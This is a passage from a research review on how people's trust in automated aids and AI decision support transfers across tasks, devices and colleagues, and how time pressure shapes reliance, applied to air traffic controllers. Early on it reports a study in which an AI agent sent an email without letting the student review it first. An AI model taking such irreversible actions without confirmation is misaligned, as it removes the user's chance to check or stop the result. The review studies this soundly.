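Robots in apartments and warehouses put little at risk. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) chose tasks that differed in their stakes and in whether the user could undo them. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. They worked with documents and an email account set up for the experiment, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

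| Task | Stakes | Researchers' label | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
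| Check an assignment before submission | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Only the email stood out, because the agent sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this as a concern, including one who had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that irreversibility, combined with another person seeing the result, lowers trust more than high stakes do. Their ratings do show that high stakes alone are not enough to lower trust, since the high-stakes submission check scored much like the low-stakes tasks. Similarly, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found that a human expert's errors lowered people's ratings of the expert in both academic advising and a higher-stakes medical scan.

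The case for irreversibility as a cause is weaker, because the researchers also labelled the submission check irreversible. But in that task the agent only named the file to submit, and the student could look at it before doing anything. Students also thought the agent had done the email task least well, which could account for some of the lower trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes.

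The clearest difference is between an agent that advises and one that acts. Decision support only advises, so a recommended turn is more like the submission check than the email, as long as the controller has time to examine it before she gives the instruction. If she doesn't, her position is closer to that of the students whose email had already been sent.

### A prediction for urgent local decisions

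None of these experiments moved anyone from planning to an urgent decision, so this prediction is an inference. Most users probably see advice to turn an aircraft now as different from a plan for tomorrow's traffic, because it is harder to get right and harder to undo. If so, a good planning record should raise trust in the local advice only a little, and a bad one should lower it by more. In the invented example above, with planning as the easier task, success at planning raises the expected chance of local success by 20 percentage points and failure lowers it by 30. Because a turn is hard to undo, users will probably also want to check the advice before acting on it, even if they think well of the tool.

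The effect of similarity in Soh and colleagues' experiment moderately supports the prediction about good records, and the lack of transfer in Law and colleagues' work is at least compatible with it. The prediction about bad records has much less support and rests mainly on the logic of the example, because Soh and colleagues' result for failures was not significant and Law and colleagues' faulty robot did not measurably reduce trust.

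Both parts also depend on how staff see the tasks. Some controllers may think a computer can separate two aircraft over the next five minutes more easily than it can forecast a day of traffic and weather. For them the asymmetry would reverse. A good planning record would carry over strongly, with a greater risk of over-reliance if the local advice is poor, and a bad record would do less harm. Before installing a tool, an employer could find out which view its staff hold by asking them to sort the tool's functions by kind and difficulty, as Soh and colleagues did with household chores.

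## Does trust spread between different aids and between people?

Most of the experiments so far kept the same AI or robot and changed its task. If a controller's radar tool is a different product from the planning tool, or if she never used the planning tool, its record can affect her trust in the radar tool only if trust spreads between products or between people. Several experiments suggest that people judge neighbouring aids as a single unit rather than individually. However, the participants were mostly students watching gauges, and a study of fighter pilots found no sign of this effect.

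### One opinion for several aids

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people tracked a moving target on a screen, to simulate flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability.

The results fitted system-wide trust, in which people judge the two aids as one unit, rather than component-specific trust, in which they judge each aid by its own record. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability and apply it to each, so that the worse aid's mistakes counted against the better one.

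In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) add that the aids in this line of work were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable. Participants could agree with an aid or ignore it, so the evidence covers what they did as well as what they said. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that the participants all came from one university and that, with only two gauges, the less reliable aid made up half the system.

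A simple formula covers both kinds of trust and everything in between:

$$\hat r_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r$$

Here $r_i$ is the reliability a person has observed in aid $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over all the aids, and $\hat r_i$ is how reliable aid $i$ seems to her. Her trust is component-specific if $w$ is 0 and system-wide if $w$ is 1. The next table applies the formula to a system in which one aid is 70 per cent reliable and the rest are 100 per cent reliable.

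| Number of aids | Every aid, if $w = 1$ | Good aids, if $w = 0.5$ | Poor aid, if $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 96.3% | 81.3% |
| 8 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 83.1% |

Researchers call the loss of trust in the good aids the pull-down effect. Pooling also raises trust in the poor aid, and more so when there are more good aids around it. With full pooling, a weak conflict tool among seven dependable displays would seem about 26 points more reliable than it is. This may be more dangerous for a controller than pull-down, because she could follow bad advice about separation rather than just lose the benefit of a useful aid.

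*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, more than earlier experiments, with aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Telling people how accurate each aid is may therefore improve their performance without getting them to treat the aids separately.

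Rice and colleagues describe another experiment with eight gauges, in which only one gauge's aid could be unreliable. Trust still spread between the aids, and false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did. If people simply averaged reliability across the aids, one poor aid in eight would lower the apparent reliability of the others by less than 4 points, which would be hard to detect. So people may weight a bad aid more heavily than the others.

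Pooling is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has seen a new tool give only three recommendations has little evidence about it, and if the tool shares radar data with others she knows well, their records are useful evidence. She should rely on those records less as she gains experience with the new tool. Experiments that last an hour give participants little time to gain that experience. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that only three studies of trust in several aids ran over multiple days, and that those three are among the few that found component-specific trust.

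Studies by Rice and colleagues show how distrust can reasonably spread from one device to others. They asked 94 people online to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants then rated their trust in five aircraft systems, including the autopilot and the landing gear. Average trust was lower after the failure, and a second study with 120 people and a faulty fuel light in a rental car gave the same result. The published tests average the failed device in with the other four, so part of the drop is lower trust in the failed device itself. But it can be reasonable for a passenger to lose some trust in the landing gear too, because the same maintenance department probably looks after the landing gear and the masks.

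How negatively people said they feel when automation fails was the only characteristic that predicted who lost more trust in the other devices. It explained about a fifth of the variation in that loss. Age, education and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss.

### When people keep aids apart

Lee and See reported process-plant research in which a fault in one control unit left trust in the others intact. Atchley's (2023) master's thesis, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, found a similar pattern. Participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When the automation for one of them, a task involving animals, became less reliable, participants lost trust only in that automation. A later attempt to repair that trust failed. Atchley warns that coding problems in another of the tasks compromised the findings, so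 the thesis is weak evidence by itself.

The study of fighter pilots had more realistic conditions but only 13 participants. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that Lyons and colleagues put experienced pilots in a cockpit simulator, where each supervised four drones at a time. The pilots watched for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone. The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase their workload.

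Dolan credits the pilots' expertise, but the study had no novices to compare them with. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 13 people, a simple paired comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Lyons himself told Dolan that the result needs replication.

Making aids look different or giving them different names does not seem to stop trust from spreading between them. The pilots' trust did not depend on whether the drones had different names and suggested capabilities. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which trust spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape.

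Giving each aid its own voice may work better. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all the rooms, and the rest had a different one for each room. The automation worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living-room lights failed 40 per cent of the time, while those in the other rooms kept working perfectly.

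| | Trust before (0–100) | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms | 45–46 | 63–68 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms | 44–46 | 41–43 |

With four voices, the students lost trust only in the living room. With one voice, their trust in the other rooms also changed, rising by about 20 points. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, but if the students had pooled their trust across rooms, trust in the other rooms would have fallen. The students may instead have compared the other rooms with the living room, so that lights that always worked looked better next to lights that didn't. If controllers do the same, a disappointing planning tool could make a mediocre conflict tool look good.

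The number of voices made no significant difference to how often students used the automation. Giving each tool its own voice could therefore make users' opinions more accurate without changing what they do. The students also needed little help, since the task was easy and they did most of it by hand.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that people need freedom in how they work to judge each aid separately. Many studies that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task, while theirs imposed none of these. If they are right, a supervisor might judge her tools separately at the planning desk but as a group at the radar, where a good reputation from planning could do the most harm. However, the idea comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and the fighter pilots judged their drones separately even when they were busy.

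### Failures of unrelated algorithms

The gauges and drones belonged to one system, which gave people a reason to group them. Other researchers have asked whether people also group aids that share only the label "algorithm". In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment with several unrelated tasks, each with its own algorithm. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use the others. *One Bad Apple* is a short conference paper, and a larger set of studies gives firmer support for this effect.

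Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. In one version an algorithm had calculated the hours for the state of Arkansas, and in the other a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or, in the second version, a person) in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology workers who read a similar story about fraud detection showed a similar gap, and in a later study the gap did not depend on people's scores on a test of knowledge about AI.

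These ratings alone do not prove that the first algorithm's failure affected how people judged the second, because no one rated the second without first reading about the first. People may simply expect algorithms to make more mistakes than officials do. But the gap in ratings remained when Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of such calculations are wrong. It disappeared when they described the failing algorithm or person as belonging to a group whose members had little in common, which a general dislike of algorithms would not explain. The second test is better, although participants who had just read that algorithms differ widely may have taken this as a hint about the expected answer.

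Longoni and colleagues conclude that people think algorithms are more alike than humans are, and so judge the others by any one of them. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), a set of four experiments, also found that people generalise more from an AI's errors than from comparable human errors, but attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. An employer could counter the first belief by telling controllers how the conflict tool differs from the planning tool, and the second by showing them that the conflict tool's makers correct errors when users report them.

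Moral judgements spread as well. In an experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one chatbot's immoral act made people think worse of chatbots in general, and one human assistant's immoral act made them think worse of human assistants in general. These judgements concern character more than reliability, but a scandal over one AI product could similarly lower control room operators' trust in the AI they use.

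### Does distrust spread more readily than trust?

Most of this work is about failure, but Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of success in *Multi-device trust transfer*. They showed 600 people, recruited online in Japan, an animation of a self-driving car parking without hitting anything. Before and after the video, participants rated their trust in a second device, either a self-driving truck that also had to park or a drone carrying luggage through a city.

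Trust in the second device rose by roughly a third of a standard deviation. It rose as much for the drone as for the truck, which conflicts with the similarity effect that Soh and colleagues found for a single robot. Some participants apparently saw parking and flying as the same task, automatic driving, which would make the two devices less different than the researchers intended. Okuoka and colleagues also did not check whether participants realised that the second device was a different one.

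As with Soh and colleagues' robots, no group rated its trust twice without watching anything in between, so part of the rise may not be due to the video. This does not affect the comparison between versions of the video. In some versions, a cartoon character operated the car and then moved to the second device. In others, each device had its own character, and overall trust in the second device rose less. Neither version differed significantly from one with no character, and ratings of whether the second device would succeed at its own task did not show this effect. Still, the result agrees with the smart-home experiment, where trust also spread less when each device had its own identity.

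Whether distrust spreads further than trust is harder to tell, because the studies showed people different things.

| Study | What participants saw or read | Spread it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Keller and Rice | A better and a worse aid, side by side | Trust and distrust, mixed together |
| Rice and colleagues | A failure, or an uneventful journey | Distrust |
| Lopez and colleagues | Four good aids, then one that began to fail | Distrust, or a contrast between aids |
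| Longoni and colleagues | A failure by an algorithm or by a person | Distrust of algorithms compared with people |
| Okuoka and colleagues | A success | Trust |

A fair test of whether distrust spreads more readily than trust would randomly assign people to see one aid succeed, see it fail or see nothing, and then measure their trust in a second aid. It would also have to account for how unexpected each outcome is, because in the Beta-Binomial model a failure changes belief in a mostly reliable aid more than a success does. Distrust would then seem to spread more readily even if people carried over the same share of every change in belief to the second aid. None of the five designs can separate this effect from a real difference in how readily distrust spreads, so they don't show that such a difference exists.

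The distinction may matter less to an employer. Failures of reliable planning tools are surprising and people talk about them, so under either explanation one failure could reduce trust more than one success increases it. But successes are far more frequent, and their effects could accumulate over a year.

### What a colleague's opinion adds

The participants who read about Arkansas had used neither algorithm. Their judgement spread both between systems and between people, as it would for a controller who hears about problems at the planning desk. Models of trust in automation mostly leave this out. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that Chiou and Lee's model of trust between a person and a machine does not cover groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread by reputation.

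Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, built a model that does include other people, and tested it on 15 pairs. Each participant used one of two drones to help search images for threats, and had three seconds to decide at each location. One drone was 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. After every session of ten locations, participants rated the drone they had just used and told their partner the rating. They then rated the drone their partner had used. Partners swapped drones at random over 15 sessions, so each could expect to use both.

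The model represents trust as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ stands for good experience and $\beta$ for bad. Working with a drone adds to both, according to how often it was right and wrong. Hearing a partner's opinion adds to only one of them. If the partner's trust $t_y$ is higher than one's own trust $t_x$, the addition is

$$\Delta\alpha = s \cdot c \cdot (t_y - t_x)$$

where $c$ is how much one trusts the partner and $s$ is how much weight one gives to hearsay. If the partner's trust is lower, a matching amount goes to $\beta$.

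The full model's predictions missed participants' ratings by an average of 0.044 for the better drone and 0.069 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model without hearsay missed by 0.075 and 0.095. This difference is only limited evidence that partners influenced each other. The full model has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, while the simpler one has four, and Guo and colleagues tested both on the same ratings they had used to fit them. More flexible models nearly always do better on such a test. The simpler model also holds trust in a drone constant while someone else is using it, so it would miss any change in those sessions, whatever the cause.

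The experiment did make secondhand reports easy to use. Partners shared a bonus, so they had no reason to mislead each other, and each heard a precise number just before giving a rating. A flow manager who praises her tool to a colleague gives no such number, and she may mean only that it saves her time.

Taken literally, the model also counts an opinion again each time someone repeats it, a flaw that real organisations may share. Suppose a controller starts with trust of 0.50, made up of 5 units of good experience and 5 of bad. A colleague whom she trusts at 0.80 says he trusts the tool at 0.90, and she gives hearsay a weight of 5. Her trust rises to 0.57. If he says the same thing on four more occasions, it reaches 0.69, although neither of them has learned anything new about the tool. A careful reasoner would count his opinion once. The same problem arises when five flow managers praise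 a tool because of the same good summer and their opinions are counted separately.

The model leaves out the pressure to comply that a superior's recommendation can create. A controller whose supervisor endorses a tool may use it because she now trusts it more, or because she thinks the supervisor will notice if she doesn't. She would accept its advice more often in both cases, but her trust would have changed only in the first. Researchers could distinguish the two by collecting trust ratings in private and comparing them with records of use.

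### How long a reputation lasts

The Beta-Binomial model gives a rough idea of how long second-hand trust survives once a controller sees the tool's errors for herself. If a reputation counts for $n_0$ observations and she then makes $n$ of her own, the share of any initial error in her belief that remains is, on average,

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0 + n}$$

A reputation worth 16 observations therefore loses half of its misleading effect after 16 pieces of local advice, but nine tenths only after 144. People who update more slowly than the model, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did, would need even more.

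Other research suggests the fall could be much faster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) compare two drivers who each lose 20 minutes on a bad detour. The driver who chose his own route shrugs it off, but many people in the position of the other driver, who followed a GPS device, would lose confidence in the device. Longoni and colleagues, reviewing related studies, report that people have no preference between a human and an algorithmic adviser until they see how each performs. Once both have made mistakes, people's reliance on the algorithm falls more than their reliance on the human, unless the algorithm can learn. Researchers disagree about which errors matter most. According to Freel et al. (2025), some think any noticeable error does about the same damage, while others think the effect depends on how easily people detect the error and how they interpret it.

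Both accounts assume that the user sees the tool's errors. A controller will notice if the tool misses a conflict that she has spotted, and a few such misses may ruin its reputation. She will seldom notice that a turn it suggested was unnecessary. A good reputation from the planning desk could therefore last for years at the radar if the tool's main fault is excessive caution, but could be lost within a week if its main fault is missing conflicts.

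## What changes when the decision must be made in seconds or minutes?

A short deadline can change how much a controller relies on a tool without changing how much she trusts it, because she has less time to act on her opinion of it. A flow manager who doubts a plan can spend an hour testing it against the forecasts, but a controller with one minute may follow advice she doubts because she can't test it, or ignore advice she would accept if she had time to read it.

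### The cost of checking

Suppose two aircraft are converging and the controller believes the tool's recommended turns are wrong 10 per cent of the time. She can read and follow the advice in 5 seconds. She can also check it against the radar first, which takes 25 seconds in total and catches 80 per cent of errors, leaving a 2 per cent chance of a wrong turn. Or she can ignore the tool and act at once on her own first idea, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A wrong turn carries a penalty of 100 points, and each second of delay adds a penalty that is larger the closer the aircraft are.

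| Cost of each second | Follow | Check, then act | Ignore | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 10.5 | 4.5 | 20 | Check |
| 1 point | 15 | 27 | 20 | Follow |
| 3 points | 25 | 77 | 20 | Ignore |

Her trust is the same in every row. Checking is better than simply following when

$$q\,p\,L > c\,t$$

where $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $q$ is the share of errors that checking catches, $L$ is the cost of an error, $c$ is the cost of a second and $t$ is the extra time that checking takes. If a second costs 0.1 points, checking is better whenever she thinks the tool is wrong more than 2.5 per cent of the time. If a second costs 1 point, that figure rises to 25 per cent. Someone who follows advice in a hurry that she would have checked at leisure is therefore not necessarily biased. She may be accepting a higher chance of error to avoid a costly delay.

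Busy people don't always weigh the choice this way. Daly's Air Force thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), describes an earlier command-and-control exercise by Fields in which participants could contact someone to verify suspect information. Participants said they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten they could.

### Advice at different stages of a decision

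How long a check takes depends partly on what the tool does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool for air traffic controllers might display the aircraft's positions, predict that two of them will come too close, recommend a turn, or send the turn to the pilot. Decision support stops at the third stage. If the tool only predicts a conflict, the controller must still work out a solution, and she may notice a mistake as she does so. If it recommends a turn, she can skip that work, but checking the recommendation requires her to do much of it.

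Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, compared aids at the second and third stages. Eighteen people matched friendly units to enemy targets. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three recommended matches, ranging from a ranked list of every option to the single best one. The aids were right 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

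Correct output from the aids made decisions faster. When an 80 per cent reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with each of the three aids that made recommendations than with the one that organised information. At 60 per cent reliability, errors by either type of aid lowered accuracy. People probably checked a recommending aid less when it was usually right, as the formula implies they should, and so missed more of its errors. But the sample was small, and the experiment did not vary the deadline.

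But showing only information isn't necessarily better in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical staff a limited time to decide whether injured patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendations than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment, because recommendations can help most on average, when most of them are right, and still do the most damage when they are wrong.

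The stage at which a tool helps also matters if trust carries over from planning to local decisions. A planning tool that forecasts sector loads helps with analysis, and the flow manager still has to choose what to do. If a controller extends her trust in those forecasts to a recommended turn, she is relying on the tool at a stage where she is less likely to notice its errors.

### What people do when load or time pressure rises

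Daly's own experiment is the clearest example of reliance changing while trust does not. Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets directed simulated aircraft against an enemy while software recommended moves. Half read that the recommendations might be unreliable because the computer system had been attacked. Within each half, ten participants had about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with as the other ten.

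| Group | Stated trust afterwards (1–6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, low load | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, high load | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, low load | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, high load | 3.38 | 62% |

Among participants who had read the warning, the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations, although its trust in the system was no higher. The software's design probably contributed. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a menu command accepted all of them at once, while directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and careful positioning.

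Daly concludes that load weakens the link between trust and use, but the evidence is borderline. The conclusion requires load to affect the warned groups more than the others, and a direct test of that difference using the printed averages just misses the usual threshold for significance. Daly also recorded only how often participants accepted recommendations, not whether the accepted ones were right, so it is unclear whether the extra acceptance was over-reliance.

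Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues measured over-reliance directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). Their 316 online participants spent 20 minutes using logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. For some participants, each puzzle had a 60-second countdown that turned red at zero but let them continue.

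When the advice appeared along with the puzzle, people without a timer gave the AI's answer in 41 per cent of the cases where it was not the best one. With a timer, they did so in 59 per cent. The timer cut their average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds but hardly changed their accuracy score (0.77 without the timer and 0.74 with it). Among people who had no AI, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The advice therefore prevented most of the loss of accuracy from hurrying, even though people followed more of its mistakes.

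Whether this is a good trade depends on the work. At those average speeds, someone without a timer would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 12 points, while someone with a timer would finish 29 and score about 22. A doctor with a full waiting room might reasonably choose the faster pace, but an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft can't make up for one wrong turn by giving more instructions.

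In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between five-minute shifts. Over-reliance was 51 per cent without the timer and 56 per cent with it. The difference was not significant, apparently because people who had worked against the clock kept up their fast pace after it was turned off. People's over-reliance in the opening shift predicted their over-reliance in later shifts only if the opening shift was timed. The result for untimed opening shifts came from only 41 people, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. But if the result holds, an employer who watches a supervisor use a tool at the planning desk may learn little about how she would use it in a hurry.

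Professionals may respond less strongly to time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

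This difference was significant, but it may not reflect greater reliance on the AI. The scale measures how far the second estimate moved from the first, in either direction. First estimates made under the countdown were less accurate. If they were also more erratic, the second estimates would have moved further from them even if people gave the AI no extra weight.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias, in which someone first placed an image on the correct side of a threshold important for genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. They found 19 cases in 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 in 280 with it. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. Some people might also have changed their answers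 after two weeks even without seeing an AI estimate.

### Why the experiments disagree

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) seems to contradict Daly. In the study, 126 students had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. An automated map of past bomb sites and enemy areas implied that one route was best, while an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (standardised coefficient −0.25), and those who saw more risk trusted the officer more (0.23).

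Daly increased the load and recorded what people accepted, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked people afterwards how hard the task had felt and how much they trusted each source. They did not analyse which route people chose. Workload may not have caused the lower trust, since a student who distrusted the map would have found the choice harder. The workload questionnaire was also unreliable, scoring 0.49 for consistency when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Even if busy people trust automation less, they may still use it more, as Daly's warned participants did.

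Experiments that did measure reliance need a different explanation. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answers first, and those with more time were more willing to switch to the AI's recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that time pressure kept people close to whichever answer came first. If so, a deadline increases reliance on advice that arrives before a person has formed a view and reduces reliance on advice that arrives later.

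The results of Swaroop and colleagues partly fit this account. When participants had to answer before seeing the advice, the timer raised over-reliance from 36 to 44 per cent, a much smaller increase than when the advice came first. But if the timer had simply made people stick to their own answers, over-reliance should have fallen.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. The aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People and the aid together still mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so people in a hurry also reject good advice.

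A controller at a radar screen may not get to choose whether she sees the tool's recommendation before or after making her own plan. If the tool alerts her to a conflict she hasn't noticed, she may stay close to the turn it recommends. If she has already planned a turn, she may stay with that, however highly she thinks of the tool.

Deadlines can also change how people use automation for planning. In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. So when a flow manager has ten minutes to replan around a closed runway, the way she uses her tool may be closer to how a controller would use it than to how she uses it on a quiet day.

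*Offloading Score* (2026) assumes that people rely on AI more under time pressure, and uses that assumption to validate a new measure of reliance. It gives 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with AI tools. A valid measure should then show more reliance in the one-hour group. The assumption is reasonable when AI saves hours of typing, but less safe when a person already has an answer and needs time to reconsider it.

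### Automation bias without a deadline

People also accept wrong output when they aren't rushed, so time pressure can't be the only cause. Daly describes a simulator experiment by Conejo and Wickens in which a targeting aid sometimes pointed to the wrong object. Pilots were very likely to choose that object even though they knew the true target and could see it on the display.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger group on a task with no deadline. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to flag an error, and the other half also had to type in the correct value.

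Having to type a correction led people to flag fewer values. They accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not change in the main statistical analysis. The extra work therefore made them more accepting of the AI in general. It may have had a similar effect on Daly's participants, who needed more clicks to override the software than to accept its advice.

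People also caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. In the controller's example, a check that caught 31 per cent of errors would be worth making only if each second of delay lost less than about 0.16 points, down from 0.4 with the 80 per cent check. A controller may quickly see that a recommended turn points at a third aircraft, but a turn based on an outdated wind forecast could look sensible.

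A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall. This is a correlation, so other differences between participants could explain it. Making the first three AI values all right or all wrong had no measurable effect on how people judged the next seven. People's existing attitudes may therefore influence their checking more than a few early examples do, which is consistent with the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

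More time does not always make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also more of its correct ones. The researchers measured how long people took but did not control it, so people could have taken longer because they already disagreed with the AI.

### Arriving with high or low trust

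In the example, the controller's starting trust has a different effect when time is short. The next table shows which choice would seem best to people with different opinions of the tool, with all other figures unchanged.

| Believed chance that the advice is wrong | A second costs 0.1 points | A second costs 1 point | A second costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (high trust) | Follow | Follow | Follow |
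| 10% | Check | Follow | Ignore |
| 30% (low trust) | Check | Ignore | Ignore |

A controller with low trust in the advice will check it if a delay does little harm, so she can still use it when it is good. When a delay would do serious harm, nobody checks, and whether she follows the advice depends on the trust she started with. Misjudging how reliable the advice is during planning can therefore do more harm when she is working at the radar.

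Suppose the controllers lose 1 point per second and the tool's local advice is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The controller with high trust follows the advice and loses 15 points on average, while the one with low trust ignores it and loses 20. If the advice is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the controller with high trust loses 35 points on average, and the one with low trust does much better. But the controller with low trust is less likely to find out if the tool improves.

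Daly's experiment comes closest to testing this because it combined doubt with a heavy workload, but the doubt came from a written warning. Participants who were both doubtful and busy accepted more advice, although according to the table they should have ignored it. They probably accepted it because ignoring the software meant more work for them, whereas the controller in the example already has a turn of her own ready.

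When time is short, how someone responds to a tool she has little trust in may depend on whether she has a quick alternative. An experienced controller usually has a practised solution and can ignore a tool she doubts. Consistent with this, Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff with more years of experience relied less on the AI. A newly qualified controller, or an experienced one facing unfamiliar traffic, may have no solution ready and follow the tool despite her doubts.

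## What have air traffic staff said about AI at the planning desk and at the radar screen?

In simulations in Madrid, flow managers and air traffic controllers both accepted AI that proposed solutions and left the decision to them. Flow managers also thought it feasible for AI to carry out its own decisions when planning the next day's traffic, but controllers were divided about this at the radar. The simulations were part of TAPAS, a European research project that reported its results in 2022. They are the closest known comparison of planning and time-critical decisions within one field, but they can't show whether trust carries over from one to the other because different people tried different tools in each.

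### Two prototypes and three levels of automation

The TAPAS project, coordinated by the Spanish air traffic management research centre CRIDA, aimed to find out when and how an AI system should explain itself to air traffic staff. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two prototypes and their trials with operational staff from ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic services. According to *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, trainers and industry representatives also took part. Neither account gives the number of participants.

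The trials used three levels of automation from the European ATM Master Plan, Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management. Only levels 1 and 2 are decision support, because the system gives increasing support but a person always starts the action. At level 2, for example, the flow manager decides whether to implement the measures the system proposes. At level 3, CORDIS explains, the system carries out its own decisions while a person monitors it.

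The planning prototype looked for hotspots, periods when demand in a sector would exceed 110 per cent of its capacity. It then proposed delaying flights on the ground or limiting their altitude to keep them out of crowded sectors. It dealt with every hotspot in a 24-hour period at once, whereas flow managers currently deal with one sector at a time. Flow managers can also change how the airspace is divided into sectors, while the prototype proposed only changes to flights.

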